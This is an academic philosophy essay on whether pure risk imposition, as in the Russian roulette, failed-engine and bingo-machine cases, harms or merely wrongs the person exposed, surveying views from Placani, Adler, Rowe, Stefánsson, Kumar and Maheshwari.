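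A slave's life plausibly goes worse because he has a master. The master has his power even when he doesn't use it, so if domination is a harm, the harm doesn't begin when he uses it. Shooter could have killed her sleeping housemate, Target, on any night of the year, and she used this power without increasing it when she played roulette. Her use of the power helps explain why the game was wrong, but it doesn't show that the game left Target worse off.

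### Danger without insult, and insult without danger

In one hypothetical case, Shooter plays Russian roulette with a sleeping woman. In another, a rotten tree has a one-in-six chance of crashing through a sleeping woman's roof and killing her. Both women wake up unhurt. The dignity account implies that the risk harmed the first woman but not the second, because a tree can't insult anyone. Bowen finds this strange, since a falling tree does the same harm whether the wind or a person brought it down. He makes a similar objection to the appeal to goodwill.

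Placani claims only that some risks are harmful, so she can accept the difference. She could add that many misfortunes, such as betrayal, require another person and are still harmful. But the comparison creates a problem for the risk harm thesis. The two women were in equal danger, so if one is worse off than the other, the danger can't be the reason.

Bowen also thinks that Placani has the explanation backwards. Shooter's act was disrespectful because she owed it to Target not to endanger her, so the disrespect can't explain why she owed it. This may not be a problem for Placani, who first argues that the act is wrong because of its aim, and only then that the wrong is also a harm. (She answers Heidi Hurd's charge of circularity by distinguishing the harm of being a target from the injury that the attacker intends.) But if Shooter harmed Target only by wronging her, that harm can't explain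 why Target had such a stringent right.

It would also be an unusual harm, because people who act with justification would never inflict it. Someone who shoots an attacker in justified self-defence harms him if the bullet hits. If the bullet misses, then on this account exposing him to the risk did him no harm, since, as Bowen says, justified self-defence isn't disrespectful.

Rowe raises a more damaging objection. In his example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench. She wants to kill him and thinks she has loaded one live bullet, but it is a blank, so Adam is never at any objective risk. Yet Beth still acts as if it were up to her whether he lives, and it is hard to see how a live bullet would have made the insult worse. Rowe concludes that if such acts harm people, the harm comes from the wrongful act, not the risk. Placani limits her argument to cases in which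 someone really raises the chance of harm, which would exclude this one, but her explanation of why it is bad to be a target applies equally to Adam.

A defender could reply that Beth did impose an evidence-relative risk, and that this is the kind that matters for dignity. Lazar's calculation depends on what Allie believes, so it would be the same if the building had been empty. Rowe objects that such a risk exists only in someone's mind. That objection is persuasive about options but less persuasive about insults, because insults depend heavily on what the other person is thinking.

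But suppose that a guest is tidying up while Target sleeps. She picks up what she has every reason to think is a toy gun, and her finger catches the trigger. The gun is actually a real revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, and it is pointing at Target's head. Target comes as close to death as she did with Shooter, but the guest hasn't disrespected her and, in the evidence-relative sense, hasn't imposed a risk on her. Anyone who defends the dignity account with this reply must accept that nearly being killed did Target no harm.

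## The view that only the bad outcome harms

Finkelstein gives an example of danger in which nobody insults or targets anyone. An airline neglects its maintenance, and one of the two engines on a passenger's plane fails during the flight. The plane lands safely, and the passenger learns about the engine only after getting off. Finkelstein thinks the flight harmed her, because she is worse off than passengers whose planes were in good order.

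Those who hold the ex post view think the risk did not harm the woman whose plane landed safely despite the engine failure. Suppose another woman flew the same route that evening on a sound plane. Both women read a magazine, landed on time and took a taxi home. If neither ever hears about the engine, nothing in the first woman's evening went worse than in the second's. The engine did fail a few metres from the first woman's seat, but an event can happen close to someone without affecting her.

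Someone who holds this view can accept that people are sometimes harmed by things they never find out about, such as a secret theft or an undiscovered affair, because the victim no longer has her savings or a faithful husband. On this view, the passenger lost nothing of this kind.

Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, separates the choice between actions from the comparison of whole lives to answer the worry that the ex post view makes too little of danger. If two policies are alike except that one gives somebody a higher risk of premature death, that is normally a reason to choose the other. The possibility that its passengers would die therefore gave the airline an excellent reason to check the engine. But it doesn't follow that a passenger who survives has had a worse life because of the risk.

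### Fear and precautions

Suppose the passenger reads about the engine the next morning and is too afraid to fly for a year. She misses her sister's wedding and has nightmares. On the ex post view, these are harms, and the airline may well be to blame for them, but they come from finding out about the danger, as Target's terror would have if Shooter had confessed.

Maheshwari calls the claim that risk harms people through such consequences the *Contingent Claim*. She rejects what she calls the *Constitutive Claim*, that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being.

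Adler suggests that a frightened person's belief, and not only the unpleasant feeling, may be part of what is bad for her. A woman who is afraid because she thinks she is about to die may be worse off than one who feels an equally unpleasant dread about nothing in particular. This still gives defenders of the ex post view no reason to count a danger that nobody suspects as a harm.

The view has the awkward consequence that, if learning about a past danger is what hurts the passenger, whoever tells her about the engine causes the only harm she suffers. The airline could then claim that it was kinder to keep quiet. The best reply is probably that people have other reasons to want the truth. The passenger can use it to choose another airline, and she may have a right to know how the company treated her. But someone who thinks she is learning of a harm she has already suffered will find this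 reply somewhat weak.

### Interests that depend on other interests

Perry suggests why people might mistake risk for harm. He thinks people have *core interests*, roughly the things that make up their well-being, such as life, health and freedom from severe pain. Core interests give rise to *secondary interests*. Since you have an interest in not getting injured, you also have an interest in other people not trying to injure you and not doing things that might. Perry's "strong intuition" is that someone who sets back only a secondary interest of this kind hasn't harmed you.

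One reason to agree is that one secondary interest can lead to another. You have an interest in your neighbour not driving drunk, and so in his not drinking when he has his car keys with him, and so perhaps in his friends not inviting him to the pub. The more remote the interest, the less tempting it is to call a setback to it a harm. If the friends invite him and he stays at home, it would be absurd to say that they harmed you.

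Perry also imagines a woman who promises a man that she will turn a pirouette at a certain time, and then doesn't. He neither relies on the promise nor ever finds out that she broke it. He had an interest in her keeping her word, and perhaps a right that she keep it, but Perry thinks it very implausible that she harmed him. Feinberg, who counts broken promises as harms of a kind, would disagree. Perry seems to be right, at least if harming someone has to make some difference to how their life goes.

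Placani accuses Perry of assuming his conclusion by supposing from the start that the risk sets back no core interest. This isn't quite fair, because Perry allows that exposing someone to a risk may frighten or insult her, which would set back a core interest, and he puts such cases aside to see whether the risk is a harm by itself. But he does rely on intuition for the answer, and he calls this part of his article tentative. Someone could still propose that safety is itself a core interest, but the closest item in Placani's summary of Feinberg's welfare interests is "a sense of security", which Target and the passenger both had.

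### Whether it is circular to call risk a harm

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has a more abstract objection, which Placani quotes. Hurd argues that a risk can't be a wrong, because "to risk is to risk a wrong". Placani takes the same argument to apply to harms. If a risk is a probability of harm, and harms include risks, then spelling out what a harm is leads to

harm = injury or a risk of harm

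= injury or a risk of (injury or a risk of harm),

and so on without end. The word one is trying to explain keeps turning up in the explanation.

Placani answers by using two notions of harm. The action of risking is a harm H1, and the outcome it may lead to is a different harm H2. When someone shoots at a stranger and misses, H1 is the setback to the stranger's dignity, and H2 is the wound he escaped. She calls H1 a "seed-harm", from which H2 may or may not grow. This is not circular, because one can explain H2 without mentioning risk, and then explain H1 as a harm that people suffer when someone exposes them to H2.

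This seems right. Criminal law similarly makes it a crime to attempt a crime. Nobody finds that circular, because lawyers can define murder and theft without mentioning attempts, and then define attempts in terms of them.

But the answer works only for someone who can say what H1 consists of. Placani can, since she thinks it is an indignity. Oberdiek can as well, because he thinks it is a loss of safe options. Someone who holds that exposure to a one-in-six risk of death is harmful simply because it is one-sixth of the way to a death has nothing to put in place of H1, and Hurd's objection does have some force against that position. (Bowen has a separate objection, about how large risk harms would have to be.)

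*Risk and the damage requirement in negligence liability* (2018) argues that risk can't coherently be the damage in a negligence case, because a court looks back to find what caused the damage, whereas risk concerns what may happen later.

### One man with several risks

The main argument for the ex post view is that no kind of probability could itself harm anyone. Most writers on risk harm understand probability as either relative frequency or degree of belief.

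A frequency belongs to a group of cases, called a *reference class*, and the same person belongs to many groups. Adler illustrates this with Felix, a 60-year-old man who exercises regularly and smokes. Suppose his town has 1,000 men his age, and their heart health over ten years is as follows.

| Group that includes Felix | Men in the group | Heart attacks | Felix's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the men | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% |
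| Men who smoke | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| Men who exercise | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| Men who smoke and exercise | 100 | 15 | 15% |

All four percentages are correct, and they are consistent because each describes a different group. But if Felix's risk is a harm that he is already suffering, it ought to have a definite size that doesn't depend on how he is grouped, just as the severity of a broken leg doesn't depend on how a hospital classifies it. It is hard to see how the harm could be more than three times as large when he is grouped with the smokers as when he is grouped with the men who exercise.

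The same happens in Roulette. About one in six trigger pulls fires the gun after a fair spin with one bullet in six chambers, but none does when the bullet has stopped two chambers away from the barrel. If Target's bullet stopped there, her case belongs to both groups.

A defender of risk harm might reply that other bad things depend on comparisons too. Whether a family is poor depends partly on how much everyone else has, and relative poverty can still be bad for the family. But the family's circumstances determine which group is relevant, because its members have to live, shop and go to school among particular people. Nothing in Felix's life makes smokers the relevant group rather than men who exercise.

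If Felix goes by the groups that doctors use, the figure he gets won't measure a harm. Doctors would presumably put him with the 100 men who both smoke and exercise, and tell him his risk of a heart attack is 15%. But suppose that researchers later find a gene that protects against heart attacks, and that Felix has always had it. His doctor will now quote a lower figure. It would be odd to say that Felix had been suffering the larger harm until the researchers published. The same thing could happen with the new figure, and with every figure after it, as long as the description of the group leaves out some cause of heart attacks.

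### Perry and Adler on frequencies

Perry takes this reasoning to its conclusion in a 2007 essay that Adler quotes. He argues that whether a risk exists, and how large it is, depends on the reference class, and that no class is uniquely correct. The only plausible candidate would be the narrowest class that takes account of every causally relevant fact, which someone with perfect knowledge could specify. For Felix, this would be the class of men exactly like him in every respect that can affect a heart.

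Suppose determinism is true, so that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Then men who are alike in all these respects will either all have heart attacks or all escape them, so the frequency in the narrowest class is always 100% or 0%. At 0% there is no risk, and at 100% the heart attack is certain and is itself the harm. Perry concludes that either way there is no basis for calling the risk itself a harm.

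This argument about frequencies resembles the objection to Finkelstein about informed desires, where risk disappeared for someone who knew where the bullet was. But it is more general because it doesn't rely on desires, so it also applies to the view that risk is bad for us whatever we want.

Adler reaches the same conclusion by going through the main theories of well-being. On some, only experiences make a life go better or worse. A frequency isn't part of anyone's experience, although a person's beliefs and fears about it may be. Other theories list objective goods, such as health or achievement, which can be good for people whatever they feel or want. Borrowing Perry's argument, Adler asks why such a list would include a frequency relative to any class but the narrowest, when every other choice is arbitrary.

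That leaves theories based on preferences. Adler imagines two possible lives for a woman called Abby. They are identical, including the dates of her birth and death, except that in one the frequency of death among people in her circumstances is higher. He asks why that difference alone would lead her to prefer the other life. He admits that it might, and that on a preference theory the higher frequency would then be bad for her. But he thinks such a preference would be so unusual that policymakers can safely ignore it.

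Perry's argument is stronger on frequencies, since someone who believes risk is a harm can answer Adler's question about Abby by saying that she would mind. But Perry needs determinism to get to 0% or 100%. Adler considers the case without determinism, where even the narrowest class might give Felix a risk of, say, 11%. Adler says only that it is hard to see why this would be a loss of any objective good, which is true but much weaker than Perry's claim.

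### A risk in someone's mind

Rowe thinks degrees of belief are even worse candidates than frequencies for the source of the harm, although they don't depend on a reference class and can be one in six whether or not determinism is true. He argues this using the case of Beth, Adam and the blank, which he calls *Russian Roulette Aggressor*.

The case is much harder to answer as an argument about risk than as an argument about dignity, since Beth did treat Adam with contempt. From Beth's point of view, there was a one-in-six chance that Adam would die. But none of the six chambers contained anything that could kill him, and he would have been unhurt even if the gun had gone off. The one-in-six risk was in Beth's mind, and Rowe says that her belief can't set back Adam's interests. He calls this the *Interference Objection*.

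Oberdiek can reply that someone can take away a person's safe options without touching him. But Beth's belief, unlike a trap, makes nothing unsafe, and Adam could have stayed on his bench all afternoon. If he had noticed the gun, he would have been terrified, but then his awareness of it would have harmed him.

The principle that what is in one person's mind can't affect another person's interests is too broad. Stefánsson points out in a footnote to *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, his reply to Rowe, that Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him, although her love would exist only in her mind. Adler similarly thinks that playing roulette behind the back of someone you despise may harm that person's dignity, and that your belief about the odds is part of what makes it a harm.

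But these are interests in what another person thinks or feels. Adam's interest in being safe isn't an interest in Beth believing he is. The guest who mistook a real revolver for a toy still endangered Target.

Oberdiek's evidence-relative notion of risk is less subjective than Rowe's argument may suggest, since it doesn't depend just on what Beth thinks. If the shop sold her the blank in a box marked "live", her one-in-six estimate has a basis outside her head, and any sensible person would share it. This makes her belief more reasonable and her action harder to excuse, but the wrong label doesn't make Adam any worse off.

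### The bingo machine

For objective risk, Rowe uses a case called *Deadly Bingo*. Beth has a lottery machine with twenty numbered balls, connected to a loaded gun pointing at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and knows nothing about it. If the machine draws ball 13, the gun fires. This time the danger is real, and assuming each ball is equally likely to be drawn, Adam has a one in twenty chance of dying.

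Rowe asks when the risk starts to harm Adam. The only possible time is when Beth presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. Setting up the machine is too early, because there is no risk until she turns it on, and by the time a ball comes out, the draw has already decided the outcome.

The question about timing isn't a serious problem by itself. A natural answer is that Adam is worse off while the balls are tumbling. Epicurus raised the same question about death, since it is unclear when death could be bad for someone who no longer exists. Adler thinks the answer is that a whole life can be worse for someone than another life she might have had, without being worse at any particular moment. A believer in risk harm could say the same about Adam.

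Rowe's argument rests mainly on the next step, which supposes a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work in the machine. After Beth presses the button, the predictor foresees that ball 13 won't come out. The prediction doesn't affect the balls, so Adam's situation is the same as it would be without the predictor. Suppose also that a guardian who looks after Adam's interests knows about the prediction and could pay to have the machine switched off. Rowe thinks she would offer nothing, since she knows that nobody is going to shoot Adam. For him, the tumbling balls are no worse than an empty gun. But if the risk itself were a harm, she should be willing to pay something to remove it.

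Finkelstein could object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If Adam minds being at risk as well as getting shot, a guardian who cared about his preferences would pay a little to satisfy both. Rowe strongly expects that the guardian wouldn't, but gives no argument for this.

The expectation is still some evidence for the view, because the guardian test doesn't rule out every harm that the victim fails to notice. Suppose the guardian knew that Adam's wife was about to begin an affair that he would never discover. Many people would expect the guardian to pay to prevent it if she could, but not to pay to stop a machine that she knows will draw ball 7.

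Another reply is that no such predictor exists, and that the risk harms Adam because people can't know how the draw will turn out. Rowe answers that this turns the risk back into a fact about what people know, and Russian Roulette Aggressor was supposed to show that such facts can't harm him.

Rowe also warns that even if someone found an interest that objective risk sets back, people could rarely act on the discovery, because they usually don't know how large an objective risk is. That is a good reason not to base rules of conduct on objective risk, but it gives little reason to deny that objective risk is harmful. Something can harm people without their knowing it, as asbestos did long before anyone knew it was dangerous.

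### Risk as the best possible judgement

In a 2024 reply to Rowe, Stefánsson concedes that in a deterministic world Rowe's objections work well against beliefs and frequencies, but he thinks a third notion of probability escapes them. Following Richard Bradley, he takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible.

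His example is a woman with a heart condition that would kill her under enough stress. She never comes under that much stress, and she never finds out about the condition. Her risk isn't merely in somebody's mind, because perhaps nobody has ever thought about her heart. The state of her heart and other facts about the world determine what an ideal reasoner would believe, even if no such reasoner exists.

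Stefánsson compares objective risk in this sense to temperature, which also depends only on facts independent of anyone's mind. A high temperature can interfere with a woman's interests, for instance by making it unsafe for her to go for a run. He thinks a risk of heart attack can likewise interfere with her interest in safety, whether or not she knows about it.

This lets him answer the question about timing. Beth begins to harm Adam when she presses the start button, provided that pressing it makes the objective probability of a shot greater than zero. He can also respond to the perfect predictor example. If someone really can foresee with certainty that ball 13 won't come out, then the best possible judgement is that it won't, so the objective probability is zero, Adam is at no risk, and the example has no bearing on whether risk is harmful. If nobody can foresee the draw, then Rowe has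 given no reason to think that a rational guardian would refuse to pay.

The reply proves too much. If perfect prediction is always possible, then the best judgement about any pure risk is that the feared outcome won't happen, so its probability is zero. The woman with the weak heart would never have been at risk, because someone with enough knowledge could have predicted that she would never come under that much stress. Target would never have been at risk either. The thesis that pure risk can harm would then have no examples, which is much the same result as Perry's.

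Stefánsson says his account makes risk harm plausible whether or not the world is deterministic. If it is, he needs some limit on what the ideal reasoner can discover or work out. He could appeal to the limits of present technology, but that has a strange result. Suppose engineers in another country build a camera that can track the balls in a lottery machine and predict the draw several seconds in advance. The best possible judgement about Adam's machine has improved, so Adam's risk has fallen, although nobody has brought the camera near him. By contrast, building a better thermometer in a distant laboratory doesn't change the temperature in the park.

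A better limit would come from physics. Perhaps nobody could ever measure the balls precisely enough to predict the draw, because tiny differences in how they start make large differences to where they end up. Then Adam's risk could be real and independent of what engineers have managed so far. But this wouldn't help much with Roulette, because once the cylinder has stopped, an X-ray would show where the bullet is. So if Shooter spun the cylinder in the corridor, Target's risk ended when it stopped turning, before Shooter opened the bedroom door.

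The comparison with temperature shows that a risk can be a real feature of the world, as Stefánsson intended, but many real features aren't harms. Heat harms a runner by doing something to her body. If she stays indoors because it is too hot to run safely, she has lost an option, which is Oberdiek's explanation. If she runs and comes home feeling fine, it is not clear that the heat harmed her. Stefánsson's answer is that the woman with the weak heart has an interest in safety, but Perry disputes that people have such an interest beyond their interest in not getting hurt.

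Stefánsson also mentions *Humean chances*, which the philosophers Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer have developed. Roughly, these are the probabilities in the simplest and most informative summary of everything that ever happens. Lottery balls come out about equally often, so a good summary gives each of the twenty balls a chance of one in twenty, even if determinism is true and someone could have predicted every draw. On this account, Adam's risk doesn't fall to zero.

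Rowe's guardian example then becomes a problem again. If the chance of ball 13 is one in twenty even when somebody knows that it won't come out, the guardian can know both the chance and the outcome, and she still has no apparent reason to pay. So Stefánsson has to say that in a deterministic world either the probability disappears when perfect prediction is possible, and there is no risk to do any harm, or it remains, and the guardian doesn't care about it. Adler's 2025 book leaves open whether chances of these other kinds could be setbacks to well-being. He suspects, citing Hoefer, that the best account of them may be close enough to frequencies for his argument to apply to them too.

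### Processes that are really chancy

None of this applies if the world isn't deterministic. According to many physicists, nothing about a radioactive atom determines when it will decay. Suppose Beth replaces her lottery machine with an atom that has a 5% chance of decaying in the next minute, and a detector that fires the gun if it does. No predictor could know the result in advance, however much she knew about the atom. Stefánsson himself says that Rowe's argument about the guardian may not make much sense for such a process.

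The guardian would certainly pay to have this device removed before the minute starts, but so would anyone who thinks that only death harms, because Adam has a 5% chance of dying. To find out whether the risk is a further harm, one has to compare Adam after the minute with someone on the next bench who had no gun pointing at him.

There is a real difference between the two men, because for a minute nothing in the universe had settled whether Adam would live. A believer in risk harm can point to this difference without relying on a reference class or on anybody's beliefs. Defenders of the ex post view can no longer object by appealing to the nature of probability, and can only compare the two men's lives, as they did with the two passengers.

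The comparison still favours the ex post view, though less decisively than Perry's argument would if determinism were true. An open possibility of death does not seem bad for someone just because it is open. Several thousand potassium atoms decay in an adult's body every second, and each decay may have some minute chance of starting a cancer. Someone could count these as thousands of tiny harms, but if two people die at ninety without ever having had cancer, few would think that the one with less potassium had the better life for that reason.

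One could also deny that risk is a matter of probability. Smith distinguishes a notion of risk based on probability from one based on normalcy. Roughly, an outcome is normal if it would need no special explanation. For example, a loaded gun firing when someone pulls the trigger needs no special explanation. Smith uses this notion to make sense of the right against risk, not to show that risk is a harm. Someone who used it to show that risk is a harm might avoid the problem about reference classes, but they would still have to explain why it is bad for Target that a shot which never came would have needed no special explanation.

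Relying on genuine chance would also separate cases that seem to belong together. Suppose Shooter has two guns. One is an ordinary revolver whose cylinder has already stopped with the bullet out of line. The other fires only if an atom decays, which has a one in six chance of happening. If only genuine chance can harm, then Shooter harms Target by pulling the trigger of the atomic gun but not by pulling the trigger of the revolver. It is hard to believe that whether Target was harmed in her sleep depends on which gun Shooter picked up.

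## The view that imposing a risk can wrong without harming

If a neighbour borrows your bicycle without asking while you are on holiday and returns it clean and undamaged, you may be no worse off, but you can still object that it was yours. Similarly, someone who thinks that Target lost nothing when the hammer fell in Roulette can still say that Shooter wronged Target. They then have to explain what duty Shooter owed Target, and why she owed it if breaking it left Target no worse off.

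### A right against risk

The simplest answer is that Target had a right. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the *Risk Thesis*, that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. He argues that this right best explains things most people already believe, such as that researchers may expose someone to radiation only if she consents, and that a bystander may use force to stop a game of roulette.

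An absolute right of this kind would forbid nearly everything people do, but McCarthy doesn't think rights are absolute. If a man will die without a small dose of a drug, he may take it from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday. The drug is still the neighbour's, so the man has to pay for it later. McCarthy concludes, following Thomson, that one may infringe a right when the good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

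McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by the drop in expected welfare. He says that someone at risk is "prospectively worse off", and he uses the size of that prospective loss to decide how much good would justify the risk, not to show that the risk is itself a harm. Shooter has to decide whether the risk is justified before she pulls the trigger, so it doesn't matter that Target's expected welfare recovers a moment later. This measure also gives Target's right the stringency it seemed to lack, since a sixth of the burden of death is large compared with a minute's excitement.

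Thomson herself doubts that there is such a right, partly because it would make trivial acts into infringements. A driver who passes a pedestrian may impose a one in ten million risk of death on her, and it sounds odd to say that he has infringed her rights. Thomson considers limiting the right to high risks, but rejects that too.

McCarthy also rejects the limit, partly because of a case in which a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will bear a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he dumps it in the river, a million people will each bear a one in a million risk. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, using the pond infringes a right and using the river infringes none, even though one should expect using the river to kill somebody and using the pond almost certainly won't. McCarthy thinks it is more natural to say that everyone has a right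 and that small infringements add up, though he admits that nobody has a clear theory of how rights add up.

He suspects, plausibly, that people dislike the idea of a trivial infringement because they still half believe that rights are absolute. Someone who picks a grape from a neighbour's vine infringes a property right, but this doesn't make property rights seem ridiculous.

Thomson's other main doubt is harder to answer. In a passage Maheshwari quotes, she says that if she plays roulette on you and no bullet fires, we can't cite the fact that she harmed you as the ground for thinking she infringed your right, "for there is no such fact". McCarthy's argument gives us a reason to believe that the right exists, but it doesn't explain much about how having the right benefited Target that night.

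### What the right protects

According to Maheshwari, Perry bases the right against risk on a person's secondary interest in other people not exposing her to injury. Perry can consistently hold this view while denying that frustrating such an interest is a harm, much as he does about the promised pirouette.

Secondary interests pose a problem for Perry because people have so many of them. You have one in your neighbour's friends not inviting him to the pub when he has his car keys, but you surely have no right that they not invite him. If some secondary interests ground rights, Perry needs a way to tell which ones do.

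In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen bases Target's right directly on her interest in not getting hurt. He starts from the *Interest Theory*, on which rights exist to protect the well-being of their holders. He concedes that cases like Roulette are a problem for most theories of rights and especially for this one. If Target's right protects her well-being, and Shooter did not affect it, it isn't obvious how Shooter could have violated the right.

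Bowen's solution borrows an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither moves, but a slight wind would knock the second ball off, so it is in danger and the first is safe. Bowen suggests that people have a right to be safe like the first ball, which requires both that others don't harm them and that others could not easily have harmed them.

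He states this more exactly as the *Safety Condition*. You have a right that someone not do something only if her doing it leaves you worse off in at least one situation close to the actual one. The loss in that situation must also be serious enough to put her under a duty. In Roulette, the cylinder could easily have stopped one notch further round, and then Target would have died.

This resembles Lazar's view that Shooter damages Target's security, but Bowen denies that safety is part of well-being. He wants people to have well-being that is safe, and if safety were part of well-being, the definition would be circular. On his view, safety is like the lock on a cash box, which protects the money but isn't part of it. Someone who picks the lock and takes nothing leaves the owner as rich as before.

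The proposal is attractive because it explains what the right is for and works even if determinism is true. But Bowen only sketches it in this article, and it has gaps. He states the Safety Condition only as a necessary condition for having a right, so meeting it doesn't prove that Target had one. The proposal also has trouble accounting for the size of a risk. If Shooter's gun had a million chambers, the bullet could still have been one notch away, and Target would still die in that nearby situation. The right against playing with such a gun would then seem to be as stringent as the right against playing with an ordinary revolver, which can't be correct.

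Bowen mentions a more familiar alternative, that people's rights depend on the evidence. On this view, Shooter acted wrongly because, given her evidence, she had a one in six chance of killing Target and nothing to gain. The view easily accounts for the case of the million chambers, where the chance would be much smaller. It also implies that Shooter acted wrongly if every cartridge in the shop was a dud that anyone would have taken for live. The Safety Condition might not imply this, because there may then be no nearby situation in which the gun fires.

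### What people may expect of one another

Suppose you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle when a driver races past, too fast for either of you to react. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, thinks the driver wronged both of you. In his view, whether someone harmed you doesn't affect whether she wronged you, only what she might owe you afterwards.

Kumar's view develops T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. To find out whether people could reasonably reject a principle, one compares the strongest objection anyone would have to it with the strongest objection anyone would have to the alternatives. Kumar adds that such principles settle what we may legitimately expect of each other, and that a person wrongs you if she doesn't act as you were entitled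 to expect.

When the principle concerns a risk, one compares the objections before the outcome is known and discounts each by the probability of the burden it describes. In Roulette, a principle allowing the game would expose people in Target's position to a one in six chance of death, while a principle banning it would deprive people in Shooter's position of a bit of fun. Target was therefore entitled to expect Shooter not to play, and Shooter wronged her by playing, whatever the outcome.

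Several problems for the risk harm thesis don't arise here. Kumar doesn't ask what Target herself wants. A principle has to cover everyone in her position, so he goes by the reasons that people in that position typically have. It makes no difference, then, whether Target wants safety for its own sake or only in order not to get shot. The miner who no longer minds the state of the roof can still complain about his employer. (These typical people have normal capacities for things like planning, so someone else would presumably have to put the baby's case for her.)

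The problem about reference classes is also much less serious on this view. Kumar accepts that his chance of going bald before fifty depends on which group of men he is put in, and he says that the choice of group should depend on what the figure is for and what people can know. That reply would fail if the risk were supposed to be a harm, but a rule about how to treat people has to use figures that people can find out. The guest who took a real revolver for a toy did not wrong Target on this view, since she had every reason to think it was harmless. Most people would probably agree, even if they think that Target had a narrow escape.

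Kumar applies the view to a case from Parfit in which a community buries nuclear waste to make life a little more comfortable over the next century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. They would not have been born under a different policy, because different people would have met and had children. Their lives were worth living, so on the comparative account the policy did not harm them, even though the radiation killed them. Kumar argues that the policy still wronged them, and that it would have wronged the people of that time even without the earthquake, because anyone living then could have objected to a principle that allowed the policy. Some will see this as a strength of the view, while others will doubt that we should care about a wrong that requires neither an injury nor a victim who could have been better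 off.

This view also gives Target a somewhat indirect complaint, that Shooter failed to follow a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Target would be more likely to say "You could have killed me!"

### Explaining the wrong by the killing that was risked

Maheshwari thinks we should take that ordinary complaint at face value. She divides explanations of why pure risks are wrong into two groups. *Isolationist* explanations appeal to a feature of the risky act, such as lost options or an insult, that is separate from what is wrong with the thing risked. On *unificationist* explanations, Shooter's game was wrong because of whatever makes killing wrong. She lists Kumar among the isolationists based on an earlier article. This is debatable because in his 2018 article the reasons for objecting to a risk are reasons for not wanting the bad event to happen.

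She gives several reasons besides the way people talk for taking unificationism seriously. Every risk is a risk *of* something, so it would be surprising if what is risked didn't help explain why risking it is wrong. If the odds are the same, it is worse to risk killing someone than to risk bruising her. And if it wouldn't be wrong to injure someone to save his life, it usually isn't wrong to risk injuring him for the same purpose.

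An isolationist who believes in risk harm can explain some of this too, by saying that the threat of a worse injury is itself a worse harm. Maheshwari answers with a case much like Rowe's case of the blank, in which Bill plays Russian roulette with the sleeping Joe, not knowing that the gun is fake. If Rowe is right, Bill does not harm Joe. But Bill still acts wrongly, and more so the worse the injury he thinks he is risking. Maheshwari does not conclude that isolationists are mistaken, because Bill might wrong Joe both by reducing his freedom and by risking his life, and a full account could include both.

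Parr and Slavny offer a unificationist explanation that they call the *Buck-Passing Account*. Suppose that killing Joe would be wrong because it would take away his future and violate his rights. On their account, risking killing him is wrong because it makes it more probable that he will lose his future and have his rights violated. They don't have to say what makes killing wrong, because they pass that question to whichever theory of killing is correct.

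Maheshwari objects that some of the things that make acts wrong don't become more probable when someone imposes a risk. Suppose that a killer's intention is part of what makes a killing wrong. If Bill plays roulette intending to kill Joe, pulling the trigger doesn't make that intention more likely, because he already has it. If he plays for fun, he has no such intention and isn't likely to form one. The account works better in an odder case, where Bill tosses a coin to decide whether to form the intention. She makes a similar point about contractualism. If a principle that nobody could reasonably reject forbids roulette, Bill violates it by playing and doesn't merely make a violation more likely.

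It seems Parr and Slavny could answer this objection by saying that a risky act is wrong because of facts it makes more probable or facts already true of it. In a passage that Maheshwari quotes, they agree that when an agent's intentions make an act wrong, those intentions also explain why it is wrong to risk the act.

Her other objection is more fundamental. To risk killing Joe just *is* to make his death more probable, so if we ask why it is wrong to risk killing him and are told that it makes the bad things about killing more probable, we may feel that we have only learned what risking is. Parr and Slavny concede that their account relies on a basic moral fact that is difficult to support by independent argument.

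### How an event that never happened can explain a wrong

Maheshwari's own proposal, the *Simple Account*, is that when it is wrong to risk doing something, this is because doing it is wrong. It is meant to answer Thomson's complaint that there is no fact to appeal to. Maheshwari agrees that there is no particular fact that Bill wrongly killed Joe, because Bill didn't kill him. But the general fact that killing is wrong holds whether or not the gun fired.

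She compares risking with trying. According to the philosopher Matthew Hanser, we can judge an unfinished act by what it could have become, so an attempted murder is wrong for the same reason as a murder. What Bill does could also have become a killing, even though he isn't trying to kill Joe.

The general fact seems too general to be the whole explanation, however. Killing is just as wrong when Shooter is asleep in her own room, or when her gun has a million chambers instead of six. It bears on this particular trigger pull because the pull might have killed Target. So the Simple Account must also assume that if an act is wrong, a significant chance of doing it counts against what one is doing. That assumption is very close to the basic moral fact that Parr and Slavny had to rely on. Maheshwari's own example of giving food to a starving person shows why the chance matters. It is fine to offer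 him a meal that has a slight risk of making him ill, but not one that certainly will.

Needing such an assumption doesn't defeat the view. If a babysitter leaves the gate to a swimming pool open all evening while the children stay upstairs, no drowning occurs that could make her action wrong. But she had a duty to shut the gate, to stop children from drowning, and she broke it as soon as she left the gate open. The possibility of a drowning is enough to explain why she had that duty. This makes it less mysterious how the possibility of Target's death could explain why Shooter wronged her. Shooter had a reason not to play when deciding whether to play, and the fact that the chamber turned out to be empty couldn't remove that reason afterwards.

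Someone who says that Shooter harmed Target can't make the same move. A duty can get its point from an event that never takes place, but a harm has to make some difference to the victim's life. This is probably the best reason for thinking that pure risks can wrong people even if they can't harm them.

### Compensation for a wrong that cost nothing

If Shooter wronged Target, she might owe Target something. On standard theories of liability, one person owes another compensation only if she caused the other harm, and usually only if she was at fault. In *Liability and risk*, McCarthy (1996) criticises each of these conditions and makes liability depend centrally on having imposed a risk.

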